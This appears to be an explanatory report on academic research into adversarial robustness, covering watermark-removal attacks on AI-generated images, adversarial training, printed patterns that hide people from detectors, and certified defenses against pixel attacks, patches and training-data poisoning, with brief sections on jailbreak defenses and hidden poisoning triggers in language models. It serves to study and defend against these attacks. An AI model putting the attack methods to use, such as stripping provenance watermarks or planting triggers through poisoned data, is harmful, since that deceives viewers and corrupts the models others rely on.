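WAVES tested attacks chosen by its own researchers. To see what others could do, Maryland researchers and colleagues elsewhere organized a public competition at NeurIPS 2024, a major machine-learning conference. Erasing the Invisible (2024) gave entrants watermarked pictures and scored them on how many watermarks they removed and how well they preserved the pictures. Human judges chose the winners so that nobody could win by exploiting a flaw in the quality scores. Entrants in the "black-box" track received only the pictures, while those in the "beige-box" track also received details of the watermarking methods, according to the competition's *getting started* page.

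The competition attracted 298 teams and 2,722 submissions. On average, the top five teams in both tracks removed the watermarks from at least 89% of the pictures while keeping the visual quality high, according to *A Technical Report on "Erasing the Invisible"*, by Ding, An and colleagues including Feizi, Goldstein and Huang.

These were the best teams, and they had more than seven weeks and feedback on their submissions, so their success rate is a poor guide to what a casual user with a photo editor could do. It is more relevant to a well-funded propaganda campaign than the results for ordinary cropping and compression are. The black-box track also shows that keeping the watermarking method secret is not enough to protect it.

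### Image watermarks in 2026

Companies have adopted image watermarks despite these weaknesses. Google's SynthID marks text, images, video and audio (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining SynthID*). Google says more than 180 billion items carry the mark and names OpenAI and Nvidia among its partners, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026). Apple's iOS 27.2 adds the mark to pictures from its Image Playground app and to some AI-edited photographs, Chawake (2026) reports in *iOS 27.2 adds hidden SynthID watermark to AI images*.

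The hidden mark has also become more important because visible labels are now optional on some pictures. In August 2026, Google began letting users remove the visible watermark from its AI content while keeping the hidden SynthID mark (Bonk, 2026, *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content*). Viewers of pictures without the visible watermark need a detector to find the hidden one.

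In October, Google opened a public website that checks for marks from its own tools and those of its partners, according to Kohli (2026) in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*. Romero (2026) reported in *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* that support for Apple's models would follow "soon".

A public detector solves one of Tree-Ring's practical problems by letting a newspaper check a picture itself. But it may also help attackers, who can use it to check whether they have removed the mark. Wen and colleagues had counted private detection as an advantage of Tree-Ring because it prevents this. If the detector finds no mark, that is only weak evidence that the picture is real, because many generators don't use SynthID and someone may have removed the mark.

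The number of marked items shows how widely the mark is used, not how robust it is. According to the gen-ai.news report, the mark survives common edits such as compression, cropping and color changes, which are much milder than the attacks in the NeurIPS challenge. WAVES did not include SynthID, so its rankings don't show how SynthID compares with StegaStamp or Tree-Ring.

Researchers now have better tools for such comparisons. The 2025 survey *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* describes WAVES as the first comprehensive benchmark of its kind. It also covers MarkDiffusion, an open toolkit for adding and testing watermarks.

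Another approach is to prove that a watermark will survive. In *Certifiably Robust Image Watermark*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2024) introduced what they describe as the first image watermarks with guarantees against both removal and forgery. They used randomized smoothing, which runs a model on many randomly altered copies of an input and combines the answers. Such guarantees usually hold only up to a limit on pixel changes, and even a small rotation can exceed that limit because it changes pixels across the whole picture.

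## What did Maryland learn from attacks on image recognition?

Before they worked on watermarks, Goldstein and Feizi studied the small pixel changes that make image classifiers fail. Goldstein's group greatly reduced the computation that a leading defense required and tested whether printed patterns could hide people from cameras. The two groups together asked whether any classifier could be fully robust.

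### Training on attacked images

In ordinary training, software gives a neural network a batch of labeled pictures, measures its error and adjusts its internal numbers, or weights, to reduce that error. Adversarial training adds a search before each adjustment. The software looks for the small change to each picture that raises the error most, and then trains the network on the changed pictures. If L is the error and θ stands for the weights, the goal is

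min over θ of the average of [max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y)].

Nobody can find the exact maximum for a large network, so the software approximates it in steps. At each step it computes a gradient, which shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the error. It then shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the error and trims any change that exceeds the budget ε. Researchers call this search projected gradient descent (PGD).

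Each gradient takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. Ordinary training needs one such pair of passes to adjust the weights. A seven-step search adds seven more, for a total of eight. In general, a K-step search multiplies the work by about K + 1.

Researchers accepted this extra computation because adversarial training was one of the few defenses that survived strong attacks. But few had enough computing power to use it on ImageNet, which has more than a million pictures. One team had used 128 graphics processors to do so.

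### Free adversarial training

In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) removed almost all of the extra computation that adversarial training requires. The backward pass used to adjust the weights can also produce the gradient for the pixels, so their method updates both with a single pass.

That gives each picture only one step of attack. The software therefore trains on the same batch m times in a row, and the change to each picture can grow stronger with each replay. To keep the total work constant, it makes only 1/m as many passes through the whole collection. Each new batch starts with the changes from the previous one.

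The table shows results for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 8 brightness steps, the usual limit.

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 0.0% | 780 |
| Free, m = 2 | 91.5% | 33.4% | 816 |
| Free, m = 8 | 86.0% | 46.3% | 785 |
| Seven-step search | 87.3% | 45.5% | 5,418 |

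Free training matched the robustness of the seven-step search in about a seventh of the time. Both methods lowered the classifier's accuracy on unaltered images by eight or nine percentage points.

On ImageNet, free training produced a classifier with 64.4% accuracy on unaltered images and 43.4% under attacks that could change each pixel by up to 2 brightness steps. An ordinary classifier scored 76.0% on unaltered images and less than 0.1% under attack. Free training took under 50 hours on one workstation with four graphics processors.

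Free training didn't always match a full search. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4 steps, it gave 31.8% accuracy under attack, while training with a two-step search gave 36.3% but took about 3.5 times as long. A larger network trained with the free method nearly reached 36.3%, but took 2.4 times as long to train as the smaller one.

### A faster method that can collapse

Eric Wong, then at Carnegie Mellon University and later at Penn, found an even simpler method. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) showed that training on one-step attacks can be enough if the search starts from a random change within the budget instead of from the original picture. Researchers had long dismissed one-step training because the resulting networks failed against attacks with several steps.

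Their method reached 45% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 after 6 minutes of training, while free training had originally taken more than 10 hours. Most of that speedup came from general techniques for faster training, such as a better learning schedule and less precise arithmetic. With the same techniques, free training and the seven-step search each took about 17 minutes, so free training was no longer faster than the seven-step search. Training with the one-step attack was a little under three times as fast as either.

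On ImageNet, the fast method reached about 43% accuracy under attack in 12 hours, while free training took 52 hours to reach about the same level. Free training had higher accuracy on unaltered images, at 64.4% compared with 60.9%.

The fast method can also fail suddenly, a problem Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. When they made the single step too large, accuracy under attack was 0%, although ordinary accuracy was still 86%. The network had learned to resist the one-step attack but not stronger ones. When they stopped training as soon as robustness dropped, accuracy under attack was 40%, but ordinary accuracy was only 71%.

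*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) examined one such collapse, in which accuracy under a ten-step attack fell from 45% to 0.5% during one pass through the training data. Pan compared the collapsed weights with their running average, which had stayed robust. Moving from the average to the collapsed weights destroyed 69% to 77% of the robustness but changed the training error by no more than 7.5%, so the training error provided almost no signal for correcting the drift.

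To prevent collapse, Pan resets the weights to their running average when robustness on separate test pictures drops. This worked in every run of a more elaborate one-step method, which collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs without the reset. It doesn't work for the most basic one-step training, because the running average eventually drifts too.

Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, compared more than twenty training methods, including the older ones. They trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with each method and tested it with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.

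| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full search with averaged weights | 82.4% | 50.5% | 117 |
| Free | 75.2% | 44.3% | 33 |
| Fast, with random start | 77.7% | 43.1% | 32 |
| LIET (2025) | 80.7% | 50.0% | 43 |

The fast method's accuracy under attack had a standard deviation of 5.3 points across three runs, compared with 0.2 for free training. LIET, a newer one-step method, was nearly as robust as the full search and took well under half the time. Pan and Yao helped develop LIET, so a comparison by another group would be useful. Free training is no longer competitive on accuracy, but researchers still use it to produce robust models with little compute, as *Defense That Attacks* (2025) did.

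### Patterns on posters and sweatshirts

Attacks on digital files assume the attacker can edit the picture after the camera takes it. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (Wu, Lim and colleagues, 2019) tested whether a printed pattern could hide a person from an object detector, a program that draws boxes around the things it recognizes. Detectors are harder to fool than classifiers because they consider hundreds or thousands of overlapping boxes, any of which can reveal the person.

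In digital tests, the researchers pasted patterns onto photographs of people. They measured average precision, a score out of 100 that is higher when a detector finds more of the people and makes fewer false detections. YOLOv2, a popular detector, scored 63.6 on the original photographs. A plain gray patch lowered the score to 48.0 just by covering part of each person, while a pattern made to fool YOLOv2 lowered it to 10.7. The same pattern lowered the score of a detector with a different design from 82.2 to 21.5, so an attacker may not need access to the target system.

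The patterns were less effective when printed on paper and cloth. The researchers photographed people holding posters at 15 locations and a person wearing printed clothing at ten. Sweatshirts with the YOLOv2 patterns hid the wearer from that detector about 50% of the time, but they didn't work well against other detectors. The 50% figure is a rough estimate because there were only 40 photographs of each garment.

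To find out why the patterns lost strength, Wu and colleagues made paper dolls by dressing printed photographs in paper patterns. Although the dolls closely reproduced the digital images, they fooled the detector only slightly more often than the posters did. The researchers concluded that most of the loss came from the camera, which blurs fine detail into pixels, compresses the picture and adjusts it automatically. When the patterns are worn as clothing, folding and stretching also weaken them.

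Later tests found a similar gap between digital and printed attacks. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025), one detector's average confidence in objects such as cars and stop signs fell to 0.55 when patterns were added digitally, but was 0.88 when they were printed. Distance also helps the detector. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) reports that average precision rose from 60% to 85% as the camera moved back to 9 meters. An attack's success rate on digital images is therefore a poor estimate of the danger to a real camera system, though a security camera that failed half the time would still be a serious problem.

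### Are adversarial examples inevitable?

Because so many defenses had failed, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, including Goldstein and Feizi, looked for limits that apply to every classifier. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) treats each picture as a point in a space with one dimension for every pixel value, and its argument relies on a surprising fact about such spaces.

On an ordinary globe with a radius of 1, about 45% of the surface lies more than 0.1 north of the equator. On a sphere of the same radius in 3,072 dimensions, one for each value in a CIFAR-10 picture, the share is less than 1 in 7 million, so almost all of the northern half is very close to the southern half.

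Now suppose a classifier gives the label "cat" to no more than half of such a sphere. The other labels then cover at least half. A theorem called the isoperimetric inequality shows that at least as many points lie near a region of that size as lie near a half sphere, whatever the region's shape. Almost every point labeled "cat" is therefore a short step from a point with another label. For an n-dimensional sphere in this sense, the share of cat pictures that the classifier labels correctly and that have no adversarial example within a distance ε is at most

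V × √(π/8) × e^(−(n − 1)ε²/2).

V measures how concentrated the cat pictures are. It is 1 if they are spread evenly over the sphere and grows as they occupy a smaller region.

The conclusion depends heavily on V. In the example above, the formula no longer guarantees adversarial examples once V exceeds about 7 million. Real photographs are far from evenly spread, because neighboring pixels usually have similar colors. Nobody knows V for a real class such as cats.

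Real pixel values also lie in a cube, with each value between 0 and 1, rather than on a sphere. Shafahi and colleagues proved a similar theorem for the cube when the budget limits the total distance between two pictures. The result is much weaker for the more common budget, which limits the change to each pixel. Both theorems apply only to classifiers that label every possible input. A classifier that can return "don't know" may avoid the limit, but an attacker could then push ordinary pictures into that category. The theorems prove only that adversarial examples exist, and finding them could still take too much computation.

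The number of pixels matters less than many researchers had assumed. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged pictures of handwritten digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. They proved that this leaves the basic limit unchanged if the attacker's budget grows in proportion. They then compared 3,136-pixel digits with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have almost the same number of values. The photographs were far more vulnerable, even after adversarial training, probably because they vary in more complicated ways, which makes their classes less concentrated.

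The paper ends by calling its title question "ill-posed", because the limit depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the measure of distance. *The Role of Input Dimensionality* (2026) cites a later proof that adversarial examples are not inevitable if each class is concentrated enough. This is consistent with the Maryland result, which assumes that classes are spread out. It is still unclear which description better fits real photographs.

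### Robust image classification in 2026

Image classifiers are much more robust than in 2019, but the problem is still unsolved. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analyzed 186 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard. The most robust CIFAR-10 model correctly classified 93.6% of unmodified pictures and 75.28% under AutoAttack, with the same budget of 8 brightness steps as in the free-training tests. The best ordinary classifier scored 99.5% on unmodified pictures. None of the leaderboard's CIFAR-10 models was newer than 2024.

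More computing power alone probably won't close the gap. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, reached 74% accuracy under attack using 300 million artificial training pictures. They predicted that this accuracy would level off near 90%, and that reaching human performance with current methods would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 advanced chips. In a small test, people also scored only about 90% on the attacked pictures. Some attacks had changed a picture so much that its original label no longer fit, so even a perfect classifier could not be expected to score 100%.

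Robust classifiers still label some pictures differently from people. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated 1,008 pictures on which pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each of the four classifiers matched people's choices about half the time on the pictures made to split it from another, but the average had to be 50% because every choice agrees with exactly one classifier in the pair. A fairer test used 17 other robust models that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

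### From pixels to tokens

The most useful lesson for language models is that defenses need testing against stronger attacks than those used in training. One-step training produced networks that resisted the attack they had trained on but failed against stronger ones, and a jailbreak defense can fail in the same way. The inevitability argument resembles Feizi's later limit on AI-text detectors. Each sets a limit on every possible algorithm based on how the data are distributed, so each is only as informative as researchers' knowledge of that distribution.

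The search method was harder to transfer to text. Software can follow the gradient by making a pixel slightly brighter, but there is no token 1% of the way from "cat" to "dog". It can use the gradient to pick replacement tokens that might help an attacker, but then has to run the model to check them. It can't check every suffix, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ suffixes of 20 tokens.

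Repeating such a search throughout training would take far more computation than seven extra passes through a small image classifier, and training a large language model already takes a lot. Bartoldson and colleagues note that researchers have questioned whether hardening these models is practical. Defenses such as SmoothLLM avoid this extra training by altering the prompt instead of the model's weights.

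## What can be proved about a model under attack?

Adversarial training makes a classifier harder to attack, but a stronger attack may still succeed. Feizi's group worked on defenses that come with a proof. Most of them take a vote, either among one model's predictions on altered copies of an input or among many models each trained on part of the data. An attacker who can change only a few votes cannot overturn a large majority.

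### Randomized smoothing

The group built on a method that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had recently made practical for large pictures. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turned an ordinary classifier into a "smoothed" one as follows:

1. The software makes many copies of a picture and adds random noise to every pixel value. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ (sigma), on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.
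2. The ordinary classifier labels each noisy copy.
3. The smoothed classifier returns the most common label.

Let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets the top label. If p is above one half, no attack smaller than

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the smoothed classifier's answer. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations from the mean below which a share p of a bell curve lies. The size of an attack is the square root of the sum of its squared changes to the pixel values. At σ = 0.5 and p = 0.98, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.05 and R is about 1.03. An attack of size 1 could turn one pixel value from black to white, or change 1,000 values by about 8 of 255 brightness steps each.

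The proof asks how much damage an attack can do to the vote. Changing the picture by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount, but the new cloud still overlaps the old one. In the worst case, the boundary between the two labels is a flat wall that the cloud moves straight toward. The top label's probability then falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ),

where Φ is the share of a bell curve below a given point. In the example, an attack of size 0.5 can lower the probability from 98% to 85% at most, and it takes an attack of size 1.03 to reach 50%. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius without knowing more about the classifier than its label probabilities.

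Certified accuracy is the share of pictures that a classifier labels correctly with a certificate of at least a given radius. On ImageNet, three classifiers achieved certified accuracies of 49% at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0, respectively. Larger radii required more noise, which hides detail, so the classifiers' ordinary accuracy also fell, from 67% to 57% and 44%.

The certificates were also slow to compute. The software can't calculate p exactly for a neural network, so it estimated a lower limit from 100,000 noisy copies of each picture, which took 110 seconds per ImageNet picture. Each certificate had at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, this test can't certify a radius larger than about 3.8σ.

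Labeling a picture without a certificate took only 100 copies and 0.15 seconds. The software abstains when the vote among so few copies is too close, and an attacker may be able to exploit this. A change slightly smaller than the certified radius can't make the wrong label win, but it can make the vote close enough that the software often gives no answer.

The theorem holds for any classifier, but the radius is useful only if the classifier can recognize noisy pictures. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports that certified accuracy drops sharply if the classifier was trained only on clean pictures. A company therefore usually can't certify an existing model as it is.

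### Why large pictures are harder to protect

Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee against attacks up to a given total size, while the usual test for image classifiers limits the change to each pixel value. If a picture has d values and the attacker changes each by ε, the total size is ε√d. A guarantee of radius R therefore covers changes of up to R/√d per value.

A color picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. The square root of that is about 388, so a radius of 1 covers a change of only 1/388, or 0.0026, to every value, which is less than one brightness step. The usual test allows changes of 8 steps, or 0.031, which would require a radius of about 12. With 100,000 noisy copies, σ would then have to be at least 3.2, more than three times the difference between black and white.

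A different kind of noise might seem to be the solution, but Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, proved that it can't help much. They considered noise that the software draws independently for each pixel value from the same symmetric distribution. If there are only two labels, the largest change per value that anyone can certify is at most

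σ / √(2d(1 − p)).

At σ = 0.5 and p = 0.98, this upper limit is 0.0064 for the 224-pixel picture. The best possible noise could therefore improve on bell-curve noise by a factor of at most 2.4, and its guarantee would still cover fewer than two brightness steps.

The proof considers an attacker who brightens a picture by adding ε to each of its d values, which raises their sum by dε. Independent noise with standard deviation σ on each value partly cancels out, so the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of only σ√d. As pictures get larger, the attacker's effect on the sum therefore grows faster than the noise meant to hide it. The type of noise matters little because the sum of many independent numbers roughly follows a bell curve.

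Cohen and colleagues had pointed out a possible way around this. A larger version of the same picture remains recognizable under more noise because more pixels show the same thing. Kumar and colleagues confirmed this for CIFAR-10 photographs at three sizes. At the lowest noise level, the classifier's higher accuracy on larger pictures more than made up for the extra dimensions.

ImageNet has larger pictures than CIFAR-10 and a harder task. From CIFAR-10 to ImageNet, at the same noise level, the guarantee per pixel shrank almost as fast as the formula predicts. This comparison is more relevant in practice because people usually use large pictures for tasks that need the extra detail.

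The theorem doesn't cover noise that depends on the picture, or certificates that use more than the label probabilities. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) takes another approach, smoothing in a space with fewer dimensions. The theorem also doesn't apply to attackers who can change only a small part of the picture, and much stronger guarantees are possible against them.

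### Stickers and other patches

A sticker on a stop sign changes few pixels in a picture of the sign but can change them completely. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, modeled this as an attacker who can fill any one square of m by m pixels in the picture with anything.

Their most successful defense shows the classifier one vertical strip of the picture, s pixels wide, and blanks out the rest. It repeats this for every horizontal position, with strips that run off one edge continuing at the other. A picture that is w pixels wide therefore produces w strips, each of which can vote for a label. A patch can touch only m + s − 1 of them. At worst, each of those strips takes a vote from the leading label and gives one to its rival, so the answer can't change if the lead is more than

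2(m + s − 1).

CIFAR-10 pictures are 32 pixels wide. With strips 4 pixels wide, a 5-by-5 patch touches 8 of the 32 strips. If "cat" leads "dog" by 25 votes to 7, the attacker can narrow the vote to 17 to 15, but "cat" still wins.

A strip of 4 pixels contains surprisingly useful information. On CIFAR-10, the defense had 83.8% ordinary accuracy and 57.6% certified accuracy against 5-by-5 patches. An earlier certified defense from Goldstein's group had reached 47.8% and 30.3%, respectively.

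On ImageNet, certified accuracy against patches of 42 by 42 pixels was only 13.9%. Goldstein's group had recently attacked the leading empirical defense and reduced its accuracy to 14%, about the same. Choosing the certified defense for its guarantee would mean much lower accuracy on unaltered pictures, because it labeled 44.6% of them correctly, compared with 71% for the empirical defense.

The method needs little computation because it can check every strip instead of drawing random samples. A CIFAR-10 picture takes 32 passes through the network and about 0.006 seconds on one graphics processor, while an ImageNet picture takes about 2.5 seconds of processor time. Checking every strip also removes the small chance of a wrong certificate. Later researchers combined the method with vision transformers, which process a picture as a set of small tiles. This improved certified accuracy and reduced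 computation, according to *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023).

The guarantee covers one patch of a stated size, so an attacker who uses several patches may defeat it. *Filtered-ViT* (2025) gives the example of medical images, where flaws can be irregular and spread over several regions. Levine and Feizi also tested their classifier against small changes to every pixel, which can affect all the strips at once, and it did somewhat worse than an undefended classifier.

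### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also tamper with a model's training data, which researchers call poisoning. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) considered an attacker who can add or remove a limited number of training examples, where the added examples can contain anything.

Their defense uses a hash function to assign each example to one of k groups, trains a separate model on each group, and lets the k models vote. The assignment depends only on the example, so adding one example can't move the others. Training must also be repeatable, which requires a fixed order of examples and fixed random seeds. Each added or removed example then affects exactly one model.

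Suppose 50 models vote on a picture, with 30 votes for "cat", 12 for "dog" and 8 for other labels. At worst, each added or removed example switches one model from "cat" to "dog", which reduces the lead by two. Nine such changes produce a tie at 21 votes each. The software breaks ties in a fixed order, so the guarantee covers nine changes if "cat" comes first and eight if "dog" does.

Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it removes the original from one group and may add the altered version to another. The guarantee for this vote therefore covers only four altered examples, regardless of how ties are broken.

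Levine and Feizi also studied an attacker who can change labels but not pictures. All the models can then share visual features learned from all the pictures without labels, and only the labels need to be divided among the models. The table shows results for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training pictures. The last column gives the number of changes at which certified accuracy is 50%.

| What the attacker can do | Models | Ordinary accuracy | Changes covered |
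|---|---|---|---|
| Add or remove pictures | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| Add or remove pictures | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| Change labels | 50 | 90.9% | 25 |
| Change labels | 1,000 | 89.0% | 392 |

Using more models forces an attacker to corrupt more of them, but leaves each model with less data to learn from. With 250 groups, each model trains on about 200 pictures and labels only 35% of test pictures correctly on its own. Dividing only the labels lowers accuracy much less, so 1,000 models still work well against false labels.

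Training the 50 models in the first row takes about 75 minutes in total on one graphics processor. Each prediction requires 50 passes instead of one.

Nine pictures are only 0.018% of the training set, but that is still relevant to real attacks. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) cites an experiment in which corrupting as little as 0.01% of a model's training data planted a hidden trigger. The margin between the two figures is small, especially if the attacker alters examples instead of adding them.

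Feizi's group later improved the guarantees with *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022), in which each group of examples helps to train several models. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples that any learning method can tolerate. If the conjecture is true and the individual models learn from as few examples as possible, both voting methods come within a constant factor of the limit, so there may be limited room for further progress.

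### Outputs other than labels

Voting works when many noisy copies of an input produce exactly the same answer. But a face detector returns a box, and two noisy copies of a photograph will rarely produce identical boxes. *Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) replaces the majority vote with a search for the most central answer.

Ideally, the software would return the center of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the outputs. A ball is the set of all outputs within a certain distance of a center, using any suitable measure of how much two outputs differ. Finding the exact ball can be too slow, so the software returns the output with the smallest median distance to the others. A few strange outputs have little effect on this choice, though they could shift an average considerably.

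The attacker can again make any change to the input whose total size is within a fixed limit. Suppose that after any such change, a ball of radius r around the original returned output still contains more than half of the outputs. The smallest ball that contains at least half of the outputs for the attacked input then has a radius of at most r, and the two balls must have an output in common. Their centers are therefore at most 2r apart. The faster search weakens this guarantee to 3r.

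In the face-detection test, the detector's box for the median photograph of 50 was guaranteed to overlap its original box by at least 80% under attacks of total size up to 0.5. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Each guarantee holds with 99% probability, and certification took one to three minutes per example. The test gives no certified accuracy because the guarantee compares the detector's two boxes with each other, not with the true position of the face.

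### Agents that act over time

An agent that plays a game or steers a machine makes many decisions in a row, and an attacker can watch what it does before choosing the next change. In *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) gave the attacker one budget B for all its changes over the whole game. The attacker can divide it freely, for example by saving most of it for when the ball in Pong is close to the agent's paddle.

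The defense adds fresh noise to each observation before the agent acts. If the agent wins with probability p when nobody interferes, it wins under attack with a probability of at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

This is the same formula as for a single picture, which is surprising because the attacker can now adapt to the noise. Kumar and colleagues proved that adapting doesn't help in the worst case. For some combinations of game and agent, the attacker does the most damage by using the whole budget on the first observation. An agent that normally wins 98% of the time is guaranteed to win at least 85% of the time if the budget B equals σ, and at least 52% if B is twice σ.

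The guarantee covers the total score, so it can hold even if an attack changes individual actions. Earlier methods tried to certify every action, and their guarantee for the score could fail if a single action changed.

Kumar and colleagues tested the defense on four simple tasks. In one-round Pong and Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, the defended agent's guaranteed average score was higher than an undefended agent's actual score under attack. The defense adds almost no computation during play because the agent needs only one noisy observation per step. But computing the guarantee took 10,000 complete games, which would be impractical for a physical machine without a good simulator.

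The guarantees also weakened in longer games. One round of Pong lasts about 100 steps, and the method did not scale to a full game. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) later proposed using optimization to calculate the lowest possible average score directly.

### Certificates for larger models

The number of passes is the main obstacle for larger models. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies smoothing to models that answer questions about pictures, and estimates that standard certificates need tens to hundreds of thousands of noisy samples per input. For each sample, the model must write an answer, which takes much longer than choosing a label. The paper therefore studies how the radius and accuracy depend on the number of samples, so users can choose a smaller number. It reports certified robustness against recent jailbreak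 attacks that alter a picture, but its guarantee doesn't cover changes to the accompanying text.

*RRISE* (2026) trains a second network to estimate the certified radius in a single pass, instead of running the original model thousands of times. Certified accuracy stays close to that of the slower method. This saves the most computation when someone has to check many inputs for the same model and noise.

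*LipNeXt* (2026) avoids random sampling and extends certificates to image models with billions of parameters. It belongs to a family of methods that limit how quickly a network's output can change as its input changes. Robey and his co-authors estimated this rate in 2019. Suppose the top label's score leads by g, and an attack can reduce that lead by at most K times the attack's size. Then no attack smaller than g/K can change the label, and finding g takes only one pass through the network.

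These certificates also hold with certainty, while those from randomized smoothing have a small chance of being wrong. The *LipNeXt* paper argues that even a 0.1% chance is too high for security-critical uses. At that rate, up to about 1,000 in a million certificates could be wrong on average. For most current uses, this matters less than the many inputs that get no certificate.

Text raises a more basic difficulty, because nobody can add a small amount of bell-curve noise to a word. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) concludes that certificates for language models need to be reformulated for discrete tokens. One option is to replace random words with blanks and combine the model's answers. The guarantee then holds up to a certain number of changed words, which is a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed. *CluCERT* (2025) tries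 to address this by computing the radius on a filtered version of the text that keeps its main meaning. It also aims to reduce the number of calls to the model, because earlier methods required a lot of computation.

The vote against poisoned data has a similar problem, because a language model writes a sequence of tokens rather than choosing one label from a short list, as a classifier does. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* therefore certifies only how many training examples an attacker must change to make the model produce a particular harmful word or phrase. Training only part of each model makes the method much faster but weakens the guarantee.

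The most similar methods for prompts are SmoothLLM and erase-and-check. Erase-and-check runs a safety filter on versions of a prompt with some tokens removed.

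## What does Penn's theory say robustness costs?

Adversarial training and most certified defenses made classifiers less accurate on unmodified pictures. Researchers at Penn asked how much of that loss is unavoidable, and whether a slightly weaker definition of robustness would avoid it. They began with the more basic problem of measuring how sensitive a network is to changes in its input.

### The Lipschitz constant

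The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest number L for which

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all inputs x and y.

If a network's Lipschitz constant L is 3, changing the input by 0.1 changes the output by at most 0.3. If a classifier's top label leads by a score of g, its certified radius is g/(√2 L). A loose upper bound on L makes a network look less robust than it is. For example, a lead of 4 gives a radius of 1.0 if L is 2.83, but only 0.63 if the best available upper bound on L is 4.47.

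Finding the exact constant is too hard for large networks, so researchers calculate upper bounds. The simplest method multiplies the norms of the layers, where a layer's norm is the most that its weights can lengthen an input. This can badly overestimate L, as a tiny network shows:

f(x) = relu(x) − relu(−x).

Here relu(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, so f(x) is x and L is 1. The first layer turns x into the pair (x, −x), which is √2 times as long. The second layer subtracts one number from the other, which can increase the length by another factor of √2. Multiplying the two factors gives an estimate of 2, twice the true value. With ten such blocks in a row, the estimate would be 1,024 times too high.

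### LipSDP

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a tighter bound called LipSDP. It uses the fact that the slope of relu between any two points is at least 0 and at most 1. If a neuron's input changes by a and its output by b, then b(a − b) can't be negative. LipSDP looks for weights λᵢ ≥ 0, one per neuron, such that every combination of changes satisfies

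L²‖Δx‖² − ‖Δf‖² ≥ Σ 2λᵢbᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ),

where Δx and Δf are the changes in the network's input and output. The right side is never negative, so ‖Δf‖ can't exceed L‖Δx‖. Finding the smallest L of this kind is a semidefinite program, a type of optimization problem that standard software can solve to its true minimum.

For the network 2relu(x) + relu(2y), multiplying the layer norms gives 4.47, while LipSDP gives the exact Lipschitz constant, 2.83. But for relu(x) − relu(−x), both methods give 2 instead of 1. LipSDP overestimates here because it doesn't use the constants that a network adds to its neurons' inputs. The network relu(x + 1) − relu(1 − x) has the same weights and equals 2x near x = 0, so a valid bound that depends only on the weights must be at least 2 for both networks.

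On networks trained to recognize handwritten digits, LipSDP gave tighter bounds than the two competing methods. It took about 12 minutes for a network with one hidden layer of 3,000 neurons, and about the same for the largest network tested, which had 500 layers and 50,000 neurons. But Fazlyab and colleagues split the largest network into five-layer pieces and multiplied the resulting bounds, which brings back some of the looseness that LipSDP was meant to remove.

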